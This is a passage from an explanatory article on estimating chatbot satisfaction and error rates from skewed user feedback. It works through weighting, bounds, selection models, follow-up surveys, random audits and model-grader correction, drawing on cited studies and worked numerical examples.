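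The choice of traits to weight on mattered more than the choice of weighting method. Adding political traits, such as party and voter registration, to basic ones, such as age and education, cut the average error by a further 1.4 points, while more complex methods never improved on the simplest by more than 0.3 points. On questions about political engagement, where the raw error averaged 22.3 points, weighting on basic traits removed 2.9 points, and adding political traits raised that to 11.7. Political traits made almost no difference to estimates of family composition and slightly worsened those for personal finance.

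Mercer and colleagues did not test MRP, so their study does not contradict the Xbox result. But it suggests that the Xbox polls succeeded largely because past votes and party predict the next vote so well. A chatbot developer who weights by country and plan may be more like a pollster who knows only age and education. More ratings would not fix this. In the Pew study, increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 cut the average margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the bias of one weighting method stayed at 6.3.

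### Ratings of films, songs and coats

Recommender systems, which predict what people will like, have a problem similar to that of chatbot feedback. People tend to watch and rate films they expect to enjoy, so the ratings reveal little about the films they avoid. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) applied inverse-probability weighting to such ratings. Researchers in this field call the chance of observing a rating its propensity.

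The researchers first tested the method on film ratings for which they had filled in every missing value, so they could calculate the true error of any set of predictions. They then hid about 95 per cent of the ratings, mostly low ones, and compared two flawed sets of predictions. The first set predicted five stars for some films that deserved one, and the second did so for some that deserved four. The first set was worse, with an average error of 0.102 stars against 0.026 for the second. But the visible ratings included few one-star films, so on those ratings alone the first set appeared far better, at 0.011 against 0.173. Weighting recovered both true errors almost exactly. However, the researchers had set the propensities themselves, which a developer with real users cannot do.

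They also tested the method on two collections of real ratings. In one, 15,400 users of a Yahoo service had rated songs of their choice. In the other, 290 online workers had each shopped for a coat and rated 24 of the coats they looked at. Both collections also included ratings of randomly chosen items, which were used to measure how accurate the predictions were.

| | Songs | Coats |
|---|---|---|
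| Mean squared error without weights | 1.891 | 1.202 |
| Mean squared error with weights | 0.989 | 1.093 |
| Reduction | 48% | 9% |

Schnabel and colleagues estimated the propensities differently for songs and coats. For songs, they used a small part of the random ratings, roughly 2,700, to learn how the chance that someone rated a song depended on how much they liked it. For coats, they used only known traits, such as the shopper's age group and the coat's colour. The improvement was much larger for songs, which suggests that a small random sample can be more useful than a list of traits, although the two collections differ in other ways too.

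Schnabel and colleagues found that weighting with imperfect propensities can still be much better than not weighting, though this is not guaranteed. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) shows that the weighted result stays biased if an unmeasured trait affects both the ratings and who gives them. In *Contextualizing selection bias in Mendelian randomization*, a simulation study of genetic research, weights that omitted a relevant factor sometimes produced more bias than no weights.

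### Extreme weights and trimming

Even correct weights can make an estimate less stable, because a few ratings may have to represent many conversations. Suppose users in one country account for 20 per cent of a chatbot's conversations but only 10 of its 1,000 ratings. To match the country's share of conversations, each of those 10 ratings has to count 20 times as much as an average one, while each of the other 990 counts about 0.81 times. If one of the 10 ratings changed from thumbs up to thumbs down, the overall estimate would move by 2 percentage points, compared with 0.1 without weights.

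The formula for the effective number of people also applies here, with each rating's weight *w* in place of a user's number of objections:

(Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*² = 1,000² / (10 × 20² + 990 × 0.81²) ≈ 215

The 1,000 weighted ratings estimate overall satisfaction about as precisely as 215 equally weighted ones would, if satisfaction varies as much in that country as elsewhere.

A common remedy is to trim the weights by capping the largest ones. Suppose the developer caps them at 5, and 80 per cent of users elsewhere are satisfied. The table shows the errors, in percentage points, when 50 or 75 per cent of users in the country are satisfied. Total error combines the bias with the typical chance error.

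| Weights | Bias if 50% satisfied | Total error | Bias if 75% satisfied | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | 5.8 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Capped at 5 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Full | 0 | 3.3 | 0 | 2.9 |

If the country's users are much less satisfied than others, capping gives a worse estimate than full weighting. If they are only slightly less satisfied, capping nearly halves the total error, though using no weights would work just as well. The developer cannot easily tell which case applies, because an estimate based on ten ratings has a standard error of up to 16 points.

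Capping the weights also changes the population the estimate describes. With a cap of 5, the country counts for about 6 per cent of conversations instead of 20. *Two-stage matching-adjusted indirect comparison*, a paper on comparing medical treatments across trials, notes that lower caps reduce variance further but add bias and shift the target population. It capped the weights at their 95th percentile, a choice it calls somewhat arbitrary.

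Another common rule reduces the largest 1 per cent of weights to the 99th percentile. In this example, those weights belong to the ten ratings from the underrepresented country, so the rule would give them roughly the same weight as everyone else's and undo almost the entire correction. A developer should therefore check whose ratings a cap affects before applying it. If they all come from one country, collecting more ratings there would be better than capping their weights. With 100 more ratings from typical users there, full weighting would have a chance error of about 1.4 points instead of 3.3, even if only half the country's users are satisfied.

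## When the choice to object depends on the answer's quality

Weighting by topic works only if satisfied and dissatisfied users who ask about the same topic are equally likely to respond. Suppose users have 10,000 conversations with a chatbot about travel documents and leave 100 thumbs-up and 200 thumbs-down. A developer who weights by topic can correct how much this topic counts towards the overall average, but still has to assume that 33 per cent of those users were satisfied. The true share could easily be 50 or 80 per cent.

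| | If 50% are satisfied | If 80% are satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 5,000 | 8,000 |
| Share of them who rate | 2% | 1.25% |
| Thumbs-up | 100 | 100 |
| Dissatisfied users | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of them who rate | 4% | 10% |
| Thumbs-down | 200 | 200 |

Both columns produce the same 300 ratings, so the ratings cannot show which column is true. Let *q* be the share of users who are satisfied, *r*₊ the chance that a satisfied user rates, and *r*₋ the chance that a dissatisfied user does. Then

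100 = 10,000 × *q* × *r*₊

200 = 10,000 × (1 − *q*) × *r*₋

These are two equations with three unknowns. More data of the same kind would not help, because a million conversations with 10,000 thumbs-up and 20,000 thumbs-down would fit both columns just as well. Nor would splitting the topic into passports and visas, since each new group brings two counts and three unknowns of its own. Dividing the first equation by the second gives

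*q* / (1 − *q*) = (100 / 200) × (*r*₋ / *r*₊)

The share of users who are satisfied depends on how much more likely dissatisfied users are to respond. If both groups are equally likely to respond, 33 per cent of users are satisfied. If dissatisfied users are twice as likely to respond, the figure is 50 per cent, and if they are eight times as likely, it is 80 per cent.

### What the ratings can establish alone

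The economist Charles Manski recommends starting with no assumptions at all about the people who did not respond. If ratings are sincere, at least 100 of the 10,000 users were satisfied and at least 200 were not, so true satisfaction lies somewhere between 1 and 98 per cent. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives such bounds by splitting the population in two:

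share satisfied = (share satisfied among raters × share who rate) + (share satisfied among silent users × share who are silent)

The developer knows everything on the right except the satisfaction of silent users, which could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. The gap between the bounds therefore equals the share of silent users, here 97 per cent.

Manski recounts that the statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar worst-case calculation for surveys in 1954, but later played it down because the ranges were too wide to be useful. Manski argues that researchers should accept weaker conclusions than they would like. Stronger assumptions can narrow the range, but they make the result less credible, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". He thinks it is rarely credible to assume that data are missing at random when researchers have only observed what people chose to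 do.

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of this approach, recommends adding assumptions systematically and reporting how much each one narrows the bounds. Doing this for the travel ratings gives the following.

| Assumption about dissatisfied users | Share of users satisfied |
|---|---|
| None | 1–98% |
| At least as likely to rate as satisfied users | 33–98% |
| 1 to 10 times as likely | 33–83% |
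| 1.5 to 6 times as likely | 43–75% |
| Exactly as likely | 33% |

A developer who reports only the last row presents an assumption as a measurement. The third row gives a range, which is less precise but much easier to defend, and it may be enough for some decisions. For example, if the developer had promised that 90 per cent of users would be satisfied, the range would be enough to show that the chatbot had fallen short.

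Even the assumption in the second row can be false. In *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, Dellarocas and Wood (2006) studied 51,062 eBay auctions of rare coins from 2002, after which buyers and sellers could rate each other. Buyers left comments on 68 per cent of the auctions, and 99 per cent of these comments were positive. Dellarocas and Wood estimated that only 79 per cent of buyers were satisfied, 20 per cent were mildly dissatisfied and fewer than 1 per cent were very dissatisfied. Mildly dissatisfied traders were less likely to comment than satisfied ones, and many people believed that traders kept quiet for fear of a bad rating in return.

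Employees might hesitate to criticise an assistant their employer had chosen if they thought a manager could see their ratings, even though the chatbot itself cannot retaliate. The ratings could then make satisfaction look too high.

### Borrowing knowledge of how people respond

Morandi and Viswanathan, who work at Cisco, tried to solve the problem by supplying the missing information about response rates. They tested their method on UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 64,000 requests, each with four AI replies that GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 10. They drew 5,000 requests, which gave them 20,000 replies, and counted a score of 7 or more as satisfactory. This made 62.5 per cent of the replies satisfactory, which they treated as the true rate that their estimates should recover.

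They then hid most of the scores and simulated users who rated only some of the replies. For each topic, they chose a random response rate for satisfied users between 2 and 12 per cent. In the main test, dissatisfied users were one to ten times as likely to respond, depending on the topic. The simulated users rated about 17 per cent of replies, and only 26 per cent of these ratings were positive.

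Morandi and Viswanathan compared seven estimates: the raw average, inverse-probability weighting by topic, and estimates from five Bayesian models, which combine the data with prior beliefs about unknown quantities. The table shows the errors of three of these estimates, in percentage points, as the simulated bias grew.

| Dissatisfied users' maximum advantage in response rate | Raw average | Weighting by topic | Model with informed priors |
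|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 times | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 times (main test) | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 times | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

Weighting was almost perfect when response rates differed only between topics, but failed badly when they also depended on satisfaction. The informed model held up much better, although it was the worst of the three when there was no such dependence, because it expected a bias that did not exist. (The paper's abstract puts the raw average's error at 25 to 43 points across these tests, but its detailed results show only 2.5 points in the test without this bias.)

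The other four Bayesian models had errors of 22 to 33 points in the main test, and the missing equation caused a different problem in each. The simplest assumed that satisfied and dissatisfied users on the same topic responded equally often, which makes it a version of weighting by topic. Another allowed the two response rates to differ but assumed that they were the same for every topic. It overcorrected and estimated that 85 per cent of replies were satisfactory. A third let both rates vary by topic but used only vague priors for them, and its estimate was 30 per cent, with a range from 14 to 53.

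The informed model had the same structure as this third one but stronger priors. They put the response rate at about 7 per cent for satisfied users and about 2.5 times that for dissatisfied users, with considerable uncertainty in both figures. The prior on quality itself was weak. The model's estimate of quality was 55 per cent, with a range from 38 to 72.

### How much the priors contributed

The informed model's success depended heavily on the rate at which the researchers expected satisfied users to give a thumbs-up, which was 7 per cent. In the main test, about 4.4 per cent of replies received a thumbs-up, which at that rate implies 62 per cent satisfaction, almost exactly the right answer. An expected rate of 10 per cent would have implied 44 per cent satisfaction, and a rate of 5 per cent would have implied 87 per cent.

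The 7 per cent is also the average of the 2 to 12 per cent range the researchers built into the simulator. Morandi and Viswanathan acknowledge that they calibrated this figure on historical data for the simulator. The expected ratio of 2.5 was less accurate, since the simulator's typical ratio in the main test was about 3.2. With 2.8 thumbs-down for every thumbs-up, a ratio of 2.5 implies that only 47 per cent of users were satisfied. The model's estimate of 55 per cent lies between the two figures its priors imply.

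A real developer has no simulator, so Morandi and Viswanathan suggest estimating the response rates from a dashboard that shows how many conversations receive each kind of rating. In their example, 5 per cent receive a thumbs-up and 10 per cent a thumbs-down. If the developer assumes that about half of all users are satisfied, the response rates are about 10 per cent for satisfied users and 20 per cent for dissatisfied users.

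If the developer then applies these rates to the same dashboard, the result is that half of all users are satisfied, because that was the assumption. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that the procedure isn't circular, because any satisfaction rate from 30 to 70 per cent would lead to response rates roughly within the model's broad expected range. This breadth helps keep the range of estimates wide enough to include the true rate, but the central estimate still leans towards 50 per cent. They also describe 30 to 70 per cent as wider than is reasonable for any commercial product, although they cite a deployed product with an estimated satisfaction rate of 83 per cent.

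The method may be more useful for tracking changes in satisfaction. The researchers recommend setting the expected response rates once, from past data, and keeping them fixed. If thumbs-up then become more common while people's rating habits stay the same, satisfaction has probably risen, even if its original level was a guess. But the developer would need reason to believe that habits had not changed.

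To check the ranges, Morandi and Viswanathan repeated the main test 50 times with new response rates. The informed model's 95 per cent range included the true satisfaction rate every time, while the simplest model's range never did. However, the informed model's ranges were typically 40 percentage points wide, so a developer often couldn't tell from them whether most users were satisfied. All 50 tests used the same replies, so the true rate was always 62.5 per cent. The tests show that the informed model works with different response rates, but not that it would recover a true rate of 30 or 90 per cent.

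The simulated users' feedback was also more reliable than that of real users, because they gave a thumbs-up only to replies that GPT-4 had scored as good. A real traveller might give a thumbs-up to a reply that states a false passport rule. GPT-4's scores are also biased, for example towards replies of certain lengths.

Finally, the estimates leave out the 49 per cent of replies that had no clear topic. If 55 per cent of the rest are satisfactory, and we don't assume the excluded replies are similar, the figure for all 20,000 could be from 28 to 77 per cent. When the researchers changed the clustering settings, the accuracy ranking of six estimators stayed the same, but this does not show how good the excluded replies were.

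Morandi and Viswanathan cite a deployed product with 34 per cent positive feedback and 83 per cent true quality, but these figures do not provide independent support. They come from Gupta and Morandi (2025), *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization*, a defensive publication, which describes an invention publicly so that others cannot patent it. Morandi co-wrote both documents, and Morandi and Viswanathan say that the earlier one contained no public, reproducible validation.

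The earlier publication's core method was the simplest of the five Bayesian models, and that model's range missed the true value in all 50 later tests. The 83 per cent is therefore best read as the inventors' own estimate of what their system achieved.

### Changing who responds

Another way to supply the missing information is to find something that changes how many people respond without changing how satisfied they are. The economist James Heckman developed the best-known version of this method. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, applied it to women's employment, where researchers can observe wages only for women who have jobs. For chatbot ratings, a simple version has two parts:

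a user rates if *a* + *bZ* + *u* > 0

a user is satisfied if *c* + *v* > 0

*Z* is the outside influence, such as the size of the rating button, *u* is everything else that makes a person inclined to rate, and *v* is whatever makes them satisfied or not. If *u* and *v* are unrelated, the ratings are a fair sample. If they are negatively correlated, people who are inclined to rate tend to be dissatisfied. The model estimates this correlation from how the ratings change with *Z*, and uses it to infer the satisfaction of people who never respond.

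Suppose the developer shows a small button in 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and a large one in another 10,000.

| | Small button | Large button | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 100 | 240 | 140 |
| Thumbs-down | 200 | 360 | 160 |
| Positive share | 33% | 40% | 47% |

If the large button discourages no one, the extra 300 ratings come from people who respond only when it is easy. They are more satisfied than those who respond with either button, which suggests that users who still don't respond may be even more satisfied.

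The ratings show the direction of the bias but not its full size. Because the chatbot's answers are the same in both groups, Manski's bounds for each group must contain the same true figure, but combining them narrows the range only to between 2.4 and 96.4 per cent. Heckman's model produces a single estimate by assuming a particular joint distribution for *u* and *v*, traditionally two correlated bell curves. Because 94 per cent of users stay silent even when the button is large, the estimate depends mostly on that assumption.

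HIV surveys show how the method works when many more people respond. In *Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design*, McGovern, Canning and Bärnighausen (2018) analysed a 2010 survey in rural South Africa in which 45 per cent of the women agreed to be tested. Of those tested, 27 per cent had HIV. Towards the end of the survey, interviewers gave some households a food voucher, whether or not anyone agreed to a test. Of the women who received a voucher, 58 per cent took the test, compared with 42 per cent of the others.

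The share of positive tests was higher among people who had received a voucher. A voucher cannot give anyone HIV, so this suggested that people who would normally refuse were more likely to have it. The researchers also used the identity of the interviewer, since some interviewers are better at persuading people. They compared four kinds of estimate for women:

- Bounds without assumptions about the untested women ran from 12 to 68 per cent, including sampling error.
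- The tested women alone gave 27 per cent.
- Filling in the missing results from traits such as age, education and location gave 28 per cent.
- The selection model with both vouchers and interviewers gave 37 per cent, with a range from 33 to 41.

Adjusting for known traits therefore barely changed the estimate, while the selection model raised it by about a third. But the true figure is unknown, and the result depended somewhat on the assumed pattern. With vouchers alone, the estimate was 33 per cent assuming bell curves and 39 per cent assuming the pattern that fitted best. The researchers also did not assign the vouchers at random. Nearly all went to households contacted in the last weeks, so the method works only if, after accounting for the month, people interviewed then were otherwise like the rest.

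Palma, Marra and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting for selection bias in HIV prevalence estimates*, used interviewers' identities in surveys of seven African countries. Among men in Tanzania, estimated HIV prevalence rose from 3.8 per cent with weighting to 7.9 per cent with a selection model. In Uganda it rose only from 4.2 to 4.7 per cent. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (2026) found that a similar correction made a large difference to a few survey questions about attitudes but almost none to most. A developer should not assume that a correction will always be large.

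The outside influence must also strongly affect who responds. *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (2025) describes a voting survey whose designers randomly varied the advance postcard, the title, the order of the questions and whether a cash incentive was visible. None of these changes clearly affected who replied, so the researchers instead used records of repeated attempts to contact people.

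A chatbot developer could vary the button at random, and so be more confident than the HIV researchers that the groups were alike. Requesting feedback at random would be stronger still, because it can reach people who would ignore a button of any size. Other approaches are less suitable. Comparing phone users, whose button is in a menu, with desktop users would not work if the two groups ask different questions. A friendlier tone might persuade more people to rate, but it would also change how much they liked the answer.

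### Second reports of the same problem

Having more than one report about the same event can also help. Dellarocas and Wood could estimate the satisfaction of silent eBay traders because each auction had two people who could comment. Buyers were silent in about 70 per cent of auctions where the seller complained, compared with 26 per cent of those where the seller gave praise. They modelled how often each combination of praise, complaint and silence occurred, and who commented first, which let them separate what traders had experienced from their willingness to report it. This assumes that traders did not lie about their experience. Most chatbot conversations have only one user, so this exact method does not apply to them.

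New York City's 311 service, which residents use to report problems such as fallen trees, is a closer match. If one district sends in few reports, it may have few fallen trees or few people who report them. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, separated these explanations by using repeated reports about the same tree. The first report shows that a problem exists. The number of further reports before an inspector arrives then shows how readily people in that area report such a problem:

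reporting rate = further reports / total time between first reports and inspections

Suppose two districts each have 100 reported fallen trees, and inspectors take 10 days to reach each one, which gives 1,000 tree-days of waiting per district. During that wait, residents of the first district send 50 more reports about those trees, and residents of the second send 200. The reporting rates are 0.05 and 0.2 per tree per day, so a fallen tree goes unreported for an average of 20 days in the first district and 5 days in the second.

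The rate must exclude each tree's first report. A tree enters the data only if someone has reported it, so counting that report would make residents look more vigilant than they are.

We can also use the reporting rate to estimate how many fallen trees nobody reports. If a fallen tree stays in place for 30 days unless someone reports it, the chance that nobody does is *e*^(−0.05 × 30), or 22 per cent, in the first district and 0.2 per cent in the second. The 100 reported trees therefore imply about 129 fallen trees in the first district, but only about 100 in the second.

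Liu, Bhandaram and Garg applied the method to 223,416 requests about street trees from 2017 to 2020. For one type of hazardous tree, they estimated an average delay of 2.2 days before the first report in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For damage to roots, sewers or pavements, which is harder to see, the estimated delays were 111 days in Manhattan and 221 days in Queens. Across the city, residents of areas with higher incomes and more college graduates tended to report problems faster.

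The researchers tested these estimates after Tropical Storm Isaias hit the city in August 2020, because they knew roughly when the trees had fallen. When they grouped incidents by predicted delay, the averages correlated strongly with the actual delays (0.88), but for individual incidents the correlation was only 0.20. The method is much better at comparing districts or kinds of problem than at predicting when someone will report a particular tree.

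Repeated reports were also fairly uncommon, with an average of 1.41 reports per incident, including the first. In their main model, the researchers assumed that about two-thirds of incidents could never receive a second report, perhaps because an official had already marked the tree or the request was personal. The results were similar without that assumption.

### One wrong answer and many users

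A wrong answer that a chatbot gives to many people resembles a fallen tree that many people walk past. Take the 10,000 travellers who received the three-month passport rule, and suppose the first of the 12 objections came from the 800th traveller. The developer checks the embassy's website and confirms the error. The other 9,200 travellers made 11 objections, so

*h* = 11 / 9,200 = 0.12 per cent

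The estimate uses the number of later users in place of waiting time. It measures errors rather than satisfaction because someone has checked the answer. Without that check, the developer could be measuring how often people dispute a correct rule.

The developer could then estimate how many similar errors it has missed. If 0.12 per cent of recipients also object to other wrong travel rules, the chance that none of the *n* recipients of such a rule objects is (1 − 0.0012)ⁿ.

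| Users who receive each wrong answer | Chance that nobody objects | Wrong answers implied by each one found |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 89% | 9 |
| 1,000 | 30% | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.0006% | 1 |

For rules that only 100 people ask about, ten confirmed errors would suggest about 90 errors in total. In practice, the developer would need to estimate *h* from many confirmed errors, because an estimate based on 11 objections to a single answer could be far off by chance.

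I have found no such calculation for a chatbot in the research described here.

Liu, Bhandaram and Garg suggest using their method for reports of software bugs, which many people can encounter separately. The same is true of a wrong answer that a chatbot gives repeatedly. They warn that the method does not easily handle private problems, such as bed bugs in one apartment. Much of what a chatbot produces is private in this sense. A mistaken comment on someone's essay reaches one person, so no second person can report it.

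Even for common questions, the developer has to recognise the same error in different words. One traveller may read that a passport needs "three months' validity" and another that it must not expire before a certain date. If the chatbot gives the right rule to some travellers and the wrong one to others, the developer should count only those who received the wrong one. It should stop counting when it corrects the answer. It should also count each person once, as Liu, Bhandaram and Garg tried to do by removing repeated reports from the same caller.

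Objections must also be independent of one another. It helps that chatbot users cannot normally see each other's conversations, but a forum post about the passport rule could still prompt ten complaints. The developer would then overestimate how readily users notice such errors and underestimate how many errors it had missed.

The most serious difficulty is that errors users have reported at least once may be easier to notice than errors nobody has reported. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 different wrong answers, each to 1,000 people. Users object to 50 of them 1 per cent of the time and cannot detect the other 50 at all. The developer will almost certainly find the first 50 and correctly estimate their objection rate at 1 per cent. At that rate, an error has almost no chance of going unreported, so the developer will conclude that there were about 50 wrong answers, when there were 100. More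 reports about the first 50 cannot reveal the rest. To find those, the developer would have to check answers that nobody has disputed.

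## Asking silent users and auditing random conversations

A developer can choose some silent users at random and ask whether the answer satisfied them. It can also choose conversations at random and check whether the answers were right. Both are forms of active sampling, in which the developer decides who or what enters the sample. Asking users is better for measuring satisfaction than for measuring errors, which are better measured by checking the answers.

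### Following up some of the silent users

In 1946 the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed a way to deal with people who ignore a postal questionnaire. As *Non-response follow-up for business surveys*, an article from Statistics Canada, recounts, they waited for replies and then sent interviewers to a random sample of the people who had not answered. If everyone in that sample responds, they can represent all the people who ignored the questionnaire. The combined estimate is

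estimate = (*n*₁*y*₁ + *n*₀*y*₀) / (*n*₁ + *n*₀)

Here *n*₁ people answered at first, with an average of *y*₁, and *n*₀ did not. The average in the follow-up sample is *y*₀.

Take the 10,000 travel conversations that produced 100 thumbs-up and 200 thumbs-down. Those ratings fitted 50 per cent satisfaction as well as 80. Suppose the developer picks 200 of the 9,700 silent users at random, all 200 reply, and 163 say they were satisfied. Then

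(300 × 0.333 + 9,700 × 0.815) / 10,000 = 0.80

with a margin of error of about 5 points either way.

*Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response in a Mail Survey* (Smith, 2009) describes a survey of nurses that came close to this ideal. Only 27 per cent of the nurses replied in California and 39 per cent in Pennsylvania. The researchers then randomly chose 1,300 nurses who had not replied and offered them money and a shorter questionnaire, and 91 per cent replied. In California, men made up 6.0 per cent of the nurses who replied to the original survey and 10.6 per cent of the follow-up group. But both groups gave their hospitals the same average score, 2.18 on a four-point scale.

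Nobody could have known before the follow-up that the first replies were a fair guide to the hospital scores. But adding the late replies made the estimates less precise, because a few hundred of them had to represent tens of thousands of nurses. For the share of men in California, the combined estimate had about 70 per cent less total error than the first replies alone, but for the hospital scores, where the first replies needed no correction, it had about four times the error of the first replies alone.

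Hansen and Hurwitz assumed that everyone in the follow-up would reply, which the Statistics Canada article calls unrealistic today. People who answer a request select themselves, and may have more time or like the product more. A message inside the chatbot also reaches only people who come back to it. The table shows what the 200 requests would establish without assuming anything about the people who ignore them. In every row, about 81 per cent of those who reply are satisfied. The ranges do not include chance error.

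| Share who reply | Replies | Satisfied | Possible satisfaction among all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 | 163 | 80% |
| 91% | 182 | 148 | 73–82% |
| 40% | 80 | 65 | 33–91% |
| 10% | 20 | 16 | 9–96% |

If the developer emails all 9,700 silent users and only 10 per cent reply, it learns little more than it did from the thumbs ratings. It would do better to spend the same money on persuading 200 of them to reply, with payments, reminders and a single short question. Statistical agencies similarly limit their most expensive efforts to a few people chosen at random. Mather, Boulet and Brennan (2024) report in *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys* that the Canadian Social Survey restricted its telephone follow-up in this way in two rounds.

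### Varying the request at random

If many people still ignore the request, the developer can learn something about them by randomly varying how hard it tries to get a reply. For example, it could assign each silent user at random to one of three requests.

| Request | Share who reply | Satisfied among those who reply | Satisfied among the extra people who reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 10% | 60% | |
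| Message and reminder | 30% | 70% | 75% |
| Message, reminder and $5 | 70% | 77% | 82% |

The last column is calculated by subtraction. With a reminder, 21 per cent of the whole group reply and say they are satisfied, compared with 6 per cent without one, so 15 of every 20 extra replies come from satisfied people.

Users receive one of the three requests at random, so the three groups should be equally satisfied on average, and differences between their replies must come from who replies or from how the request affects what they say. The random request is the outside influence that Heckman's selection model needs. Each stronger request brings in people who are more satisfied, so the 30 per cent who never reply are probably a satisfied group too. If 82 per cent of them are satisfied, the overall figure is 79 per cent. This estimate still requires extrapolating to 30 per cent of users, but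 94 per cent stayed silent even with the large rating button. Without any assumption about the 30 per cent, overall satisfaction lies between 54 and 84 per cent.

Because the request comes after the answer, it could change what people say about the answer but not how good the answer was. Someone who has just received $5 may be more polite, and the developer would mistake that politeness for satisfaction among hard-to-reach users.

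### Requests in AI products

Some AI companies already survey users at random. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) launched a monthly survey of a small random group of Claude users whose personal accounts are at least two weeks old. The company invites them with a banner, or by email if they mainly use a phone. The announcement, published the day the survey began, gives no response rate. The questions are about work and the economy, so the survey doesn't measure satisfaction with particular answers.

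Claude Code sometimes asks, "How is Claude doing this session?" Anthropic records either a rating from 1 to 3 or that the user dismissed the question, and describes the result as a simple measure of satisfaction. The survey collects no transcript, so nobody can tell from a rating alone whether the code was right. A setting between 0 and 1 controls the probability that the question appears. A developer who records each time the question appears can use such a setting to give every session a known chance of selection.

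Organisations that use Claude can also run their own surveys inside it. According to Anthropic's help page, administrators can see how many times a survey appeared, how many people answered and the response rate. An organisation needs the first figure to tell whether a survey got few answers because few people saw it or because most people ignored it.

The form of the question also matters. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models*, paid US crowdworkers to chat with one of six AI models and had another model interview them straight afterwards. Participants gave an average score of 4.58 out of 5. But their written comments were lukewarm, with general opinions averaging 1.97 when a model converted them to a scale where 1 was bad, 2 mediocre and 3 good. A developer who asked only for a score would have thought that users were very satisfied. The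 researchers kept 1,206 of the 1,989 sessions after removing incomplete and poor-quality ones. Paid workers may rate more generously than people with a real task to finish.

### Users who believe a wrong answer

Even if everyone replied honestly, a survey would miss most errors that users had not noticed. In the invented chain from a wrong answer to a recorded objection, 30 per cent of users noticed the error, but only 3 per cent objected on record. A survey that everyone answered could raise *h* from 3 to 30 per cent by including those who noticed the error but did not object, but the other 70 per cent would still say they believed the answer.

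Users who defer to the AI can therefore reliably report whether they were satisfied, but not whether the answer was wrong. If the developer asked 500 of the travellers who received the three-month passport rule whether the answer had helped them, nearly all might truthfully say yes. Asking whether anything was wrong might prompt some to check, but it might also prompt others to find fault with right answers, which would raise *g*.

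Asking users later what happened can work better than asking them to judge the answer. A traveller may have no opinion on passport rules but will know whether the airline let them board. Someone who used the chatbot to fix a program can say whether it ran the next day. But many answers have no such test. For example, a reader who asked about the causes of a war may never find out that the reply was wrong.

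### Checking a random sample

To measure errors directly, the developer can have experts check randomly chosen conversations, including those that drew no reaction. If they check 1,000 and find errors in 20 per cent, the margin of error at the usual 95 per cent level is

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 1,000) = 0.025

or 2.5 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 17.5 and 22.5 per cent. The margin is almost the same whether the chatbot held 100,000 conversations that month or 100 million. Meng's formula put 10,000 volunteered ratings 20 points off, so 1,000 random checks are far better evidence, though each costs much more. At ten minutes each, they would take about 167 hours, and halving the margin would take four times as long.

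Conversations for an audit should be chosen at random. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes a human check of a model's labels that used the first rows of each sample. In one sample, five of the seven genuine cases were in the first 22 rows, which would be very unlikely in a random order. The human and the model agreed perfectly on those rows, but their agreement shows little about the rest. A developer could make the same mistake by checking the most recent or shortest conversations.

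### Correcting a model grader

A model can grade every conversation cheaply, but its errors would bias the result. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced, corrects the grader's average with a random set of expert checks. Let *mᵢ* be 1 if the model grader calls the answer in conversation *i* wrong and 0 if not, and let *xᵢ* be the expert's verdict. Then

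estimate = (1 / *N*) Σ*mᵢ* − (1 / *n*) Σ(*mᵢ* − *xᵢ*)

The first sum covers all *N* conversations, and the second covers the *n* that an expert has checked.

Suppose the grader calls 12.4 per cent of 100,000 answers wrong, and experts check 1,000 of them at random.

| | Expert says wrong | Expert says right |
|---|---|---|
| Grader says wrong | 120 | 10 |
| Grader says right | 80 | 790 |

In this sample the grader flagged 13 per cent of answers and the experts found errors in 20 per cent, so the grader's figure is 7 points too low. Adding 7 points to the grader's 12.4 per cent for all the conversations gives an estimate of 19.4 per cent. This is slightly below the experts' 20 per cent because the grader flagged a higher share of answers in the sample than in the whole set, so the sample probably contained a slightly higher share of errors too.

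The margin of error is

1.96 × √(*σ*²(*m* − *x*) / *n* + *σ*²(*m*) / *N*) ≈ 1.8 points

where *σ*² is the variance of the quantity in brackets. The experts alone would need nearly 1,900 checks to match it.

A poor grader can widen the margin of error. If it had missed 140 of the 200 errors and wrongly flagged 100 right answers, the margin would be 3 points, compared with 2.5 with the experts alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by choosing how much weight to give the grader. In this case the best weight is about 0.2, which brings the margin down to 2.4 points.

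With a suitable weight, a grader saves a share of expert checks roughly equal to the square of its correlation with the experts. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) derive this rule in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* for comparisons between two systems and apply it to machine translation, where the relevant correlation is between differences in scores. In the passport developer's case, the better grader, whose correlation with the experts is about 0.7, would save about half the checks, while the poor one would save less than 4 per cent. A grader that tended to be wrong could still help, because the correction would reverse its verdicts.

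### Checking uncertain cases more often

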